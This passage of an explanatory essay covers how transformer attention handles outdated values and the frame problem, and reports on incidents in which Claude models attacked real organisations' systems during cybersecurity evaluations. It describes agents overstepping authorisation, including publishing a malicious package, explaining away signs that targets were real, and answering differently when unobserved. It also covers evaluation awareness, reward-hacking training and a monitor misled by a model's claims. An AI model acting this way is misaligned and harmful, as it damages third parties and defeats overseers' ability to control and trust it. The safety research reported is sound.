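Text after the update also matters. In 39 of 121 Pythia failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it did so only after later text. Replacing the update's key with one from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures when the question immediately followed the update. It corrected only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

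Dokme and Heck also found that an update weakens an old value's influence without removing it. They used pairs of dialogues in which the same early message stated a value and only the closing message determined whether it still applied. Hiding the early mention from attention reduced the log-probability advantage of its value by an average of 14.66 when the value was current and 6.31 when it was superseded. In a separate test, four turns after an update, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

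Old values explain only some of the errors in such conversations. Qwen-7B left 687 required details out of its queries, and Dokme and Heck classed only 38 of these omissions as cases where it preferred a wrong value. In 230 cases, their probe found no sign that the model represented the detail as required, and in 197 the model had apparently selected a suitable value but didn't use it. The other cases were unclear. These counts cover only omissions, not queries in which the model wrote an old value.

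### Competition among old values

Guo and colleagues explain the effect of repeated updates with a one-layer transformer. If the current value outscores each of *k* old values by *g*, its share of the attention they receive together is

share = e^g / (e^g + k)

This is the dispersion formula again, applied only to values of the queried variable. Unrelated text lowers the weight of all these values but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The middle columns of the table use a gap of 1.

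| Old values | Share of the current value | Share of each old value | Gap needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 6.4 |

With four old values in the context, the current value still has the highest score, but the old ones together get more attention than it does. If a model copied each value with a probability equal to its share of attention, as Guo and colleagues assume, it would return an old value 60% of the time.

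In most of their experiments, however, the model always picked the most probable token. Even with 64 old values, the current value has 2.7 times the share of any single old one, so a model that only copied would always answer correctly. An error therefore requires either a single old value to get a larger share than the current one, or other parts of the network to change the answer.

If the scores vary, having more old values could still make it more likely that one of them outscores the current one. That fits the Pythia head described above, where the strongest old value outscored the current one by 0.26 on average in failures. Being more recent doesn't reliably protect the current value, because rotary encoding can give the more distant of two matching tokens the higher score.

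### Steering attention towards the current value

If attention to old values causes errors, redirecting that attention should correct them. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, a way to do this. The user marks part of the prompt. In selected heads, the method multiplies the attention weight of every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding about 4.6 to the marked tokens' attention scores, because *e* to the power of 4.6 is about 100.

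One test of PASTA used prompts of the form "Previously, [old fact], but currently, [new fact]", followed by a question. The original Llama 7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases. This rose to 98.8% when the researchers marked the new fact with PASTA, using heads they had selected on other tasks. Putting asterisks around the new fact instead did not help. The old facts were real ones the model could have learned in training, so the test also measures whether context can override stored knowledge.

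PASTA needs someone to mark the right passage, a step that *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) tries to automate. Other methods differ in which heads they change and by how much. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes SpotLight, which guarantees an instruction a minimum share of attention in every head, and InstABoost, which adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes the limits of changing attention weights without changing the value vectors.

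Guo and colleagues call their version attention routing. At the last token of the prompt, they add a bias β to the scores of the current value and subtract it from the scores of the old ones, in up to 32 heads. In the adaptive form, the size of the bias depends on the input:

β = (m − δ) / 2, limited to between 0 and 8

Here δ is the logarithm of the current-to-old attention ratio, and *m* is the target for δ. In the example with 64 old values, δ is 1 − ln 64, or about −3.2. With *m* = 4, β is 3.6 and the current value's share of attention rises from 0.04 to 0.98.

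They compared this with a plain reminder that states the current value just before the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers on 960 dialogues.

| Model | Original | Routing | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
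| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed bias) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed bias) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

Routing did better than the reminder in three models and worse in four. In Qwen2.5-14B it corrected only 13 of 491 old-value errors, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it did no better than steering random heads. The fixed bias may partly explain the poor result in the 14B model, since the adaptive form worked in all five models listed with it.

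Routing also requires knowing the answer, because a hand-written parser must first find the current value to determine where to direct attention. The researchers acknowledge that this parser, built for the fixed phrases of these dialogues, could answer the question itself. The reminder needs the same parser but no access to the model's internals, so it is more practical wherever it works.

Routing is more informative as an experiment. Steering random heads or random positions didn't help, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy in every model. Attention can therefore control which value the model gives, but this doesn't establish that attention caused the original errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention hardly differed between failures and correct answers, yet routing more than doubled accuracy. Pushing enough attention onto a word may make a model say it, regardless of what caused the original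 error. Half of the test dialogues also contain the ambiguous remark about the old value, and the researchers didn't repeat the routing test with the clearer wording.

### Keeping old values out of the answer

A simpler fix is to remove old values before the model answers. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a test with 130 questions about current facts. Accuracy fell from 95.4% when the context contained only current values to 84.6% when it also included the history, in the form "was A; is now B". The share of answers with an outdated value rose from 0.8% to 14.6%. A system that stores facts for a model could therefore leave out the history unless the question is about it. The system would first have to detect which facts have changed, which is easier in a database than in a conversation.

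Dokme and Heck instead correct the model's query after the model writes it. Their controller uses a probe to find details that are missing or shouldn't be there, and takes the values from the conversation. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 27.2% to 37.1%.

Training could also teach a model to suppress old values, as in the variable-assignment test of Selective Attention. *Learning to Forget* (2026) proposes a trained forgetting mechanism for the same purpose, but reports results only at small scale.

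A search in October 2026 found no replications of the Berkeley study or published replies to it. Dokme and Heck's experiments support the study's claim that old values keep some influence after an update, but didn't test whether routing works on other dialogues.

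## Why do models misjudge what kind of situation they are in?

A mistaken frame affects how a model interprets whatever comes next, so it can mislead the model about many facts, whereas an outdated process number misleads it about one. In 2026, Claude models attacked the systems of real organisations while their instructions said that they were in a simulation.

### The Claude incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Models may misjudge such situations more often than the resulting rate of about one in 23,500, because in the other runs the model may never have come across a real outside system.

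All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, which are tests of hacking skill in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. Each time it eventually wrote, correctly, that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Opus assumed, almost always without checking, that it had permission to attack the system.

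Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. It noted that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", and then that publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable. But it later concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were both real. The date may have looked wrong because the model's training text came from earlier years. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model mistook the automated scanners among them for scripted actors.

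The third model, an internal research model, lost its target partway through and went looking for it. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, a security certificate matched the genuine one, but one reply seemed to arrive too fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the systems around it were targets for other competitors. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

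In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment one, since the prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to take real systems for simulated ones. It noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting, but cautioned that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to conclude that more advanced models respond better.

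A longer Anthropic assessment, published in September, shows that the caution was justified. Researchers replayed the internal model's run many times from around the point where it had recognised the company, and the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of the replays. If each block of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would still be going after 100 actions 57% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent.

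In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among runs that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A much wider search later found no other cases as serious. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, tried eight times to abandon the exercise, and attacked a stranger's machine when it could not leave. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning.

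METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. A brief news search found no published results from that investigation. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review was based only on a separate Anthropic document and didn't examine the incidents themselves.

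### Evidence in and out of context

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models, which it calls biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could cause harm).

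To test for bias, the researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called about 1% of them real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for 27%. Fresh copies of the internal model judged 66% of the outputs it had received to be real, compared with 31% during the run.

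These results show that both models could recognise much of the evidence, but the comparison overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original models commented only when the matter came up in their reasoning. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which matters because someone with good reason to expect a realistic simulation should interpret a realistic output differently from someone without that expectation.

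Anthropic also interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around the 1,400th. The share rose to about 40% after the second of two compactions, in which a summary replaces much of the earlier context. The first compaction had lowered it, so a summary doesn't reliably correct a mistaken frame.

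The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see. At least some of its answers therefore reflected something other than the evidence.

Tools for reading hidden states gave weaker hints of the same kind. One turns a hidden state into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the description suggested that the environment was real. These descriptions can be invented, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool suggests an environment is real when the model is in a simulation. Even if the descriptions are accurate, they show only that the information was available, and a model can give an outdated value while the current one is readable in its hidden states.

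What Mythos 5 wrote about its situation also had little influence on what it did. Anthropic added signs that the network was real and replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. With these signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

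Misjudgment can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. An agent that thinks its target may well be real has enough reason not to attack it. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% instead of stopping. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

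Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the results don't show how they would behave on the real internet.

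### Recognising a test or its format

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its safety scores will overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use. In the Claude incidents, evaluation awareness caused the opposite problem, because the models treated real systems as part of a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to tell test conversations from ordinary use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test conversation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, while people scored 0.819 in earlier work. Training a model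 to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

These conversations differ in format as well as purpose, so a model could score well just by recognising what test questions look like. The researchers therefore also used 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose. Both the test prompts and the ordinary prompts included some in benchmark format and some in a casual style. The best score on this set was only 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on the conversations to 0.508, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models did very well on test prompts in benchmark format but failed on almost all of the ordinary prompts in that format, so they were mostly classifying anything that looked like a benchmark as a test.

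The Claude incidents combined these features in the same misleading way, because the prompt was formatted like a test but the systems were real. However, the open models are much smaller and weaker than Claude, and Claude could use the prompt's explicit statement as well as its format.

Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states and found that rewording the prompts barely affected the probes. In Gemma2-9B-Instruct, rewording cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The researchers conclude that the models represent the difference between testing and deployment independently of format. This result isn't enough to show that, because the reworded prompts kept their meaning and the probe may have picked up their subject matter. The researchers didn't report a similarly near-perfect score on the prompts that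 separate format from purpose.

Another experiment gives better evidence that such a representation affects behaviour. Researchers pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the test-versus-deployment direction, at three layers at once. This changed both the model's judgments and how often it complied with harmful requests, while random directions had no such effect. Compliance shifted by about 7.5 percentage points. It fell when the researchers pushed towards "deployment", the opposite of what you'd expect if the model behaved well only under observation.

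Telling a model outright what kind of situation it is in also has mixed effects. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. These opposite descriptions made the models more cautious by nearly the same amount, perhaps because both implied that the answer had consequences.

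What the model thinks the test is for also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model suspect a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it suspected a capability test, and 79.8% when it suspected a safety test. Differences between the requests explain some of this gap, but not most of it. When every request counts equally, the model refused 73.6% of the time when it suspected a safety test and 38.8% when it mentioned no test. Something else in the reasoning could still have caused both the suspicion and the refusal.

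*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined whether models controlling a robot suspected they were being tested. In each of its eleven laboratory and household tasks, the instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to carry out. Six models did these tasks in six settings. In four of the settings, the model gave a single answer, such as advice or a plan. In the other two, called closed-loop settings, it gave one command at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Early versions of the tasks had often made models suspect a test, so Alt placed one or two ordinary jobs before each dangerous one.

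Among the dangerous episodes with visible reasoning, models showed suspicion of a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the closed-loop ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two GPT models rarely returned their reasoning, and the summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of suspicion, so the percentages are weak evidence about those three. Models rarely remarked that they were in a simulation, although the camera images weren't photorealistic. Models seem able to mistake a staged situation for a real one when the work looks ordinary, or a real situation for a staged one when it looks like a test.

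DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Across all six models, unsafe actions rose from 21% in the single-answer settings to 43% in the closed-loop ones. Less suspicion can explain very little of that rise. Even if suspicion caused DeepSeek's 15-point difference and had the same effect in every model, a drop in suspicion from 19% to 6% would account for only about 2 points of the increase.

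Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model safer. In one episode, DeepSeek described the task in its reasoning as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct. It then guessed that it was supposed to take the dangerous step, and took it.

### What could explain the misjudgment?

The most obvious cause in the July incidents is the prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access. If a model accepts this, the natural conclusion is that whatever it reaches is a convincing copy of the internet. The statement also came from the operator, whose messages models learn to rank above tool output. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the statement may have contributed, and asks testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended instruction still applies if the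 connection turns out to be open, which would make the original statement false.

But models can make this mistake without being told that they are offline. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it had internet access by design. According to *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), the institute's report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. None of the Claude replays described above removed the false statement from the prompt, so the size of its effect is unknown.

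Training on many staged tasks could have a similar effect, because it gives a model good reason to expect more of them. Suppose that, based on its training, a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that an exercise is simulated, and that each independent sign of the real internet is 20 times as likely to appear if the network is real than if it is simulated. By Bayes' rule, each sign divides the odds of a simulation by 20. The probability that the network is real rises from 0.1% to 2% after one sign, 29% after two and 89% after three.

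A strong expectation can delay the right conclusion, but repeated evidence should soon outweigh it. A model that expects a simulation can still keep that belief by supposing that the simulation is good enough to produce all the same evidence. Mythos 5 did this when it found many real domains and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". That explanation is weak because a convincing copy of so much of the internet is very unlikely to begin with.

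The evidence on training concerns recklessness more than misjudgment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating, and the model then behaved much worse in simulated incidents than it had before. In its later assessment, Anthropic found no single cause in training for its models' biased reasoning, which didn't become more common as training went on. None of these studies varied the number of staged tasks to see whether more of them make a model quicker to call real things simulated.

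The evidence for early commitment is better in written reasoning, where a model's own statement that it is in a simulation influences its later steps. Anthropic tested this on the internal model by editing the run shortly before the point where it originally stopped.

| Change before the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details of the company altered to look fake | 0% |
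| Reasoning starts by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by stating that the target is real | 100% |

The written conclusion clearly had a strong effect on what this model did next. However, the model didn't have to reach the inserted conclusion itself, so the experiment doesn't show that an earlier sentence caused the original mistake. It also can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because in the replays with added signs of a real network, that model often carried on even after writing that its target might be real.

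Mythos 5 was less likely to stop when more of its own turns followed a reminder to stay within the named systems. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one of its own turns followed, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A model's written reasoning can also mislead other models. When the researchers later tested one of Anthropic's monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system missed it because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

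A final possible explanation is that attention selected the wrong evidence, but none of the studies discussed here tested this. Anthropic read the models' reasoning, questioned them, interpreted their hidden states and replayed edited runs, but did not report measuring attention or changing it in an experiment. The open-model studies used probes or altered hidden states directly, and Alt observed only what the models wrote and did.

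The transcripts suggest that attention picked up at least some of the evidence, because Mythos 5 named several signs that it was on the real internet and then explained them away. Attention could still have given too much weight to the prompt's statement or to the model's earlier conclusions, much as some heads attend more to old values than to current ones. This explanation overlaps with early commitment, because in a standard transformer a sentence the model has already written can affect later tokens only through attention.

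Researchers could test whether attention to an old frame helps keep a model's mistake in place. They would give an open model a prompt that calls everything simulated, then replay recorded output from real systems. At the point where the model judges whether the systems are real, they would weaken its attention to the prompt's claim, to its own earlier conclusions, or to a random passage of the same length. Attention to the old frame was contributing to the mistake if only the first two changes led the model to classify the systems as real.

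## Does learned attention solve the frame problem?

Long before transformers, AI researchers and philosophers asked how a machine could tell which facts matter in a situation. They called this the frame problem, a name first used for a much narrower problem in logic.

### Moving one block

Suppose a robot uses logic to predict the results of its actions. It knows that block A is red and stands on the table, and it has two rules:

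- On(x, y) holds after Move(x, y)
- Colour(x, c) holds after Paint(x, c)

The robot moves A onto block B. It can now prove that A is on B, but it can't prove that A is still red, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a block changes its colour. To prove that, it needs another rule, called a frame axiom:

- Colour(x, c) holds after Move(x, y) if Colour(x, c) held before

A system that reasons in formal logic needs an axiom to prove that painting a block doesn't move it. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a designer who allows for M actions and N properties has to write almost MN of these axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms.

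John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that someone who looks up another person's phone number and dials it will get into conversation with that person. To complete the proof, they had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The obvious remedy is a general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because the rule's conclusions must be withdrawn when someone discovers an exception, and in classical logic new facts never cancel old conclusions. Researchers therefore developed logics that can withdraw conclusions, but these had their own problems. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A logic that only assumes as few changes as possible can't exclude the story in which the gun somehow became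 unloaded during the wait and the man survived. After the loading, that story contains one change, the unloading, and the expected story also contains one, the man's death. Counting changes therefore gives no reason to prefer the story in which the shot explains the change.

A later solution lists, for each property, everything that can change it. For example, a block has colour c after an action exactly when the action painted it c, or when it already had colour c and the action didn't paint it another colour. This takes one rule per property instead of one for nearly every pair of action and property. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

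Transformers avoid this version of the problem because nobody gives them axioms. A fact stated early in a conversation stays in the context. Their problem is closer to the opposite, since outdated values can keep influencing the answer after an update.

### The robot and the bomb

The logical solutions depend on a designer who has already worked out what each action can change. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagined a robot that has to work this out for itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

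The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after the robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each implication relevant or irrelevant so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still adding to its list of things to ignore when its bomb explodes. Marvin Minsky had made a similar point about logic. If designers add rules about relevance, the system still derives every unwanted conclusion, along with a statement that each one is irrelevant.

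More accurate knowledge wouldn't save these robots. Dennett supposes that the second robot knows the probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. It would still have to find that fact among all the others before the bomb went off.

Jerry Fodor's work suggests why a designer can't simply restrict the search. His *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) notes that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length, so the visual system evidently doesn't use everything a person knows. Thinking isn't restricted in this way, and Fodor holds that any belief could turn out to be relevant to any other. For example, whether a developer can safely restart a server might depend on a public holiday in another country.

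Fast retrieval doesn't remove this difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but someone first has to work out that bananas and mandolins matter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Hubert Dreyfus objected to any attempt to write rules for relevance. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The important result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is exposed if it is cleaning. A designer could write separate rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context from its relevant features. Deciding which features are relevant requires a wider context, which the robot would have to recognise in the same way, and so on without end.

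Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they are already involved in what they are doing, and their familiarity with the world makes some things stand out. Wheeler (2008) writes in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. But Dreyfus doesn't explain how familiarity picks out the right things, so he tells us more about where to look for a solution than about how one would work.

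Not all philosophers accept that these are versions of one problem. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the objections grouped under that name "merely superficially related".

### Minsky's frames

In 1974 Minsky proposed a partial solution using what he called frames, which are stored outlines of typical situations with default assumptions about them. A frame for a child's birthday party might include guests, presents and a cake. A machine that recognised a party could look for these things and assume that everything else was normal, without proving it. A language model's frame, meaning its working interpretation, doesn't have to be a stored outline of this kind.

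Dennett saw the appeal of this approach, because stereotypes let a machine ignore most of what it knows. But programs built this way usually couldn't recover from misreading events that departed too far from the stereotype, and a designer had to add a provision for each new case. The machine also has to choose the right frame first, which brings back Dreyfus's regress.

### The case for attention

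Learned attention avoids several of the assumptions that made Dennett's robots fail. It needs no explicit rules about relevance, because training sets the matrices that produce the scores. It also needs no separate step for ignoring things. The third robot derived irrelevant conclusions one at a time and listed them, whereas an attention head scores all the visible tokens together and gives poor matches little weight. A standard head still scores every token in its context, but each score is a dot product, which takes far less computation than a proof.

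The scores can also depend on the task. Queries and keys come from hidden states that already include information from the surrounding text, so a sentence about a shelf can get a high score when the task is cleaning and a low one when the task is making tea. This gives a reply to Dreyfus's regress, because the first layer doesn't need to recognise the context before computing its scores, and each later layer starts from the partial interpretation that earlier layers have produced. The process ends at the last layer, though the interpretation may still be wrong.

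Learned attention partly resembles the approach Dreyfus favoured. He admired Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns that neural activity settles into, and these patterns determine what an animal responds to. Training likewise shapes what a transformer treats as relevant, without anyone writing rules for it. But the similarity is limited because transformers do seem to use the kind of representations Dreyfus wanted to do without, since researchers can read many facts from their hidden states.

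Fodor compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. For a single token, the model's fixed number of layers determines when computation stops. The problem returns when a model reasons in writing, because it then has to determine when it has reasoned enough. *Reasoning Shift* showed that irrelevant material in the context can make a model stop earlier.

### A test with 13 entries

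If learned attention can pick out what is relevant, language models should handle everyday cases without being told what to ignore. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested this with one task on the frame problem and one on the symbol grounding problem. It covered 12 models, one of them in two versions, for a total of 13 entries.

In the frame task, the model plays a city guide directing someone to the library. The prompt lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, flowers in a park and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to state which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds a path closure near a café and a train trip to a museum. Each model answered five times, and ChatGPT-4o graded every answer out of 60.

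ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models, Phi 3, scored 28.0, and several others scored 10 or less. The second task, about an imaginary object called a "kluben", tests whether a model can give meaning to a new word and adds little about relevance.

The grading is a serious weakness. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and no person checked the scores, though Oka did hide the models' names. Oka also describes the answers from the ordinary and compressed versions of Phi 3 as superficially identical, but they scored 28 and 19. If that description is right, similar answers can differ by nine points, which is more than the gap between ChatGPT-4o and Claude. Part of each score is for finding the best route, but nobody could check which route was best because the prompt contains no map.

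More importantly, the prompt mostly removes the problem that defeated Dennett's robots, because it lists ten candidate facts and the model only has to pick the ones that matter. The first robot failed because nobody asked it about the bomb. The results do suggest that the commercial models of early 2025 could sort a short list sensibly, and newer models are probably better at it. A single scenario can't show much more than that, and Oka didn't measure attention.

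Alt's robot tests are closer to Dennett's story, because the instruction sounds harmless and the danger is somewhere in the scene. Models much newer than Oka's often acted unsafely in these tests. They may sometimes have detected the danger and acted anyway, but the results are still a reason not to treat success on a written list as a solution to the frame problem.

### Where the problem comes back

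Attention can only rank what is already in the context. If the public holiday that makes a restart unsafe is recorded in a calendar file that the assistant hasn't opened, attention can't give it any weight. The assistant could search for the file, but it would first have to identify the calendar as relevant.

However, a model isn't limited to its context, because its parameters also store a great deal of knowledge from training. For example, it may have learned that holidays affect online traffic, which could lead it to check the calendar. Knowledge from training can therefore help the model decide where to look, which attention over the current context can't do by itself.

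A person or program also has to choose what goes into the context. A retrieval system picks documents, a summary drops most of a long session, and in sparse attention an indexer leaves out most of a long context. These are all decisions about relevance, made before the model's attention heads compute their weights. A larger context requires fewer of these decisions, but it also adds distractors and outdated values that compete with the right information.

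Classical AI programs used a similar shortcut, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They updated the facts that their actions had changed and left the rest alone. The coding agent with the outdated shipping threshold made the kind of mistake this strategy allows. Its own actions hadn't changed the threshold, so it had no obvious reason to read the file again.

People overlook relevant facts too, so it may be unfair to ask machines to guarantee that they won't. Fodor accepted that human reasoning is limited but replied that this doesn't explain how anyone decides what to consider and what to leave out. For a transformer, part of the explanation is that training determines what the model attends to. This explains why a model can do well in situations like those in its training text, but it gives much less assurance about unfamiliar situations, where something that has rarely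 mattered before may matter.

The parameters normally stay fixed while a model is in use, so instructions and examples can change which tokens get high scores only through matrices set in training. Nobody has tested whether training on staged tasks led the Claude models to expect a simulation. If it did, they misread real systems much as Minsky's programs misread unusual situations.

Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, argue that any machine meant to acquire meaning from language faces a contemporary version of the frame problem. Some philosophers had already argued that the problem arises for neural networks as well as for logic. If the problem is the need to select what is relevant, the examples of the calendar file and the indexer support this view. But needing to select what is relevant doesn't make it impossible, and experiments are needed to find out how well a trained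 model does it.

Even a model that always selected the right context might not explain how people do it. Dennett raised this worry about logical systems. A robot could cope well in a realistic environment even if its internal processes had little in common with a person's. An engineer could accept such a robot as a solution, but a psychologist would still need to explain how people select what is relevant.

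### Does relevance require a living thing?

Other researchers think more training can't close the gap. In 2012, John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argued that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself, because relevant things have no property in common. They compared relevance to biological fitness, which takes a different form in every species. On their view, science can still explain relevance realization, the process by which an agent keeps adjusting what it treats as relevant by balancing competing demands, such as using what it already knows and exploring for something better.

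This part of the view is compatible with learned attention, which also works without a definition of relevance. In 2024, Jaeger and colleagues went further, arguing that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. It lives in what they call a large world, where it has to turn vague situations into definite problems, while an algorithm works in a small world that someone has already defined. They concluded that relevance realization is not a form of computation, so no algorithm could fully reproduce it.

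One reply is that the need to survive explains why anything matters to an animal, but not how the animal picks out what matters. A hungry deer can still fail to notice a wolf. Another reply is that people often judge relevance for someone else. A doctor can tell which symptom matters to a patient's survival without being in danger, so a system might track what matters to its user without having anything at stake. Defenders of the view can answer that the doctor is also a living thing and learned to judge relevance as one.

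It is also unclear how small a language model's world is. Its designers choose the tokens and the training objective, but they don't list the situations in which it will be used, and its training text contains many vague problems that people had to define for themselves. The dispute lacks a task that a system with no life to protect should fail however well it is trained. Researchers could test the view if it predicted such a task. Without that prediction, the view may still be right about what makes something matter to an organism, but it gives little guidance about which requests a model will misread.

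### A global workspace

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a different solution in 2005. According to Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), they pointed out that the original problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only through formal logic. They based their alternative on Baars's global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and these compete for access to a shared workspace that makes the winner's information available to all the others.

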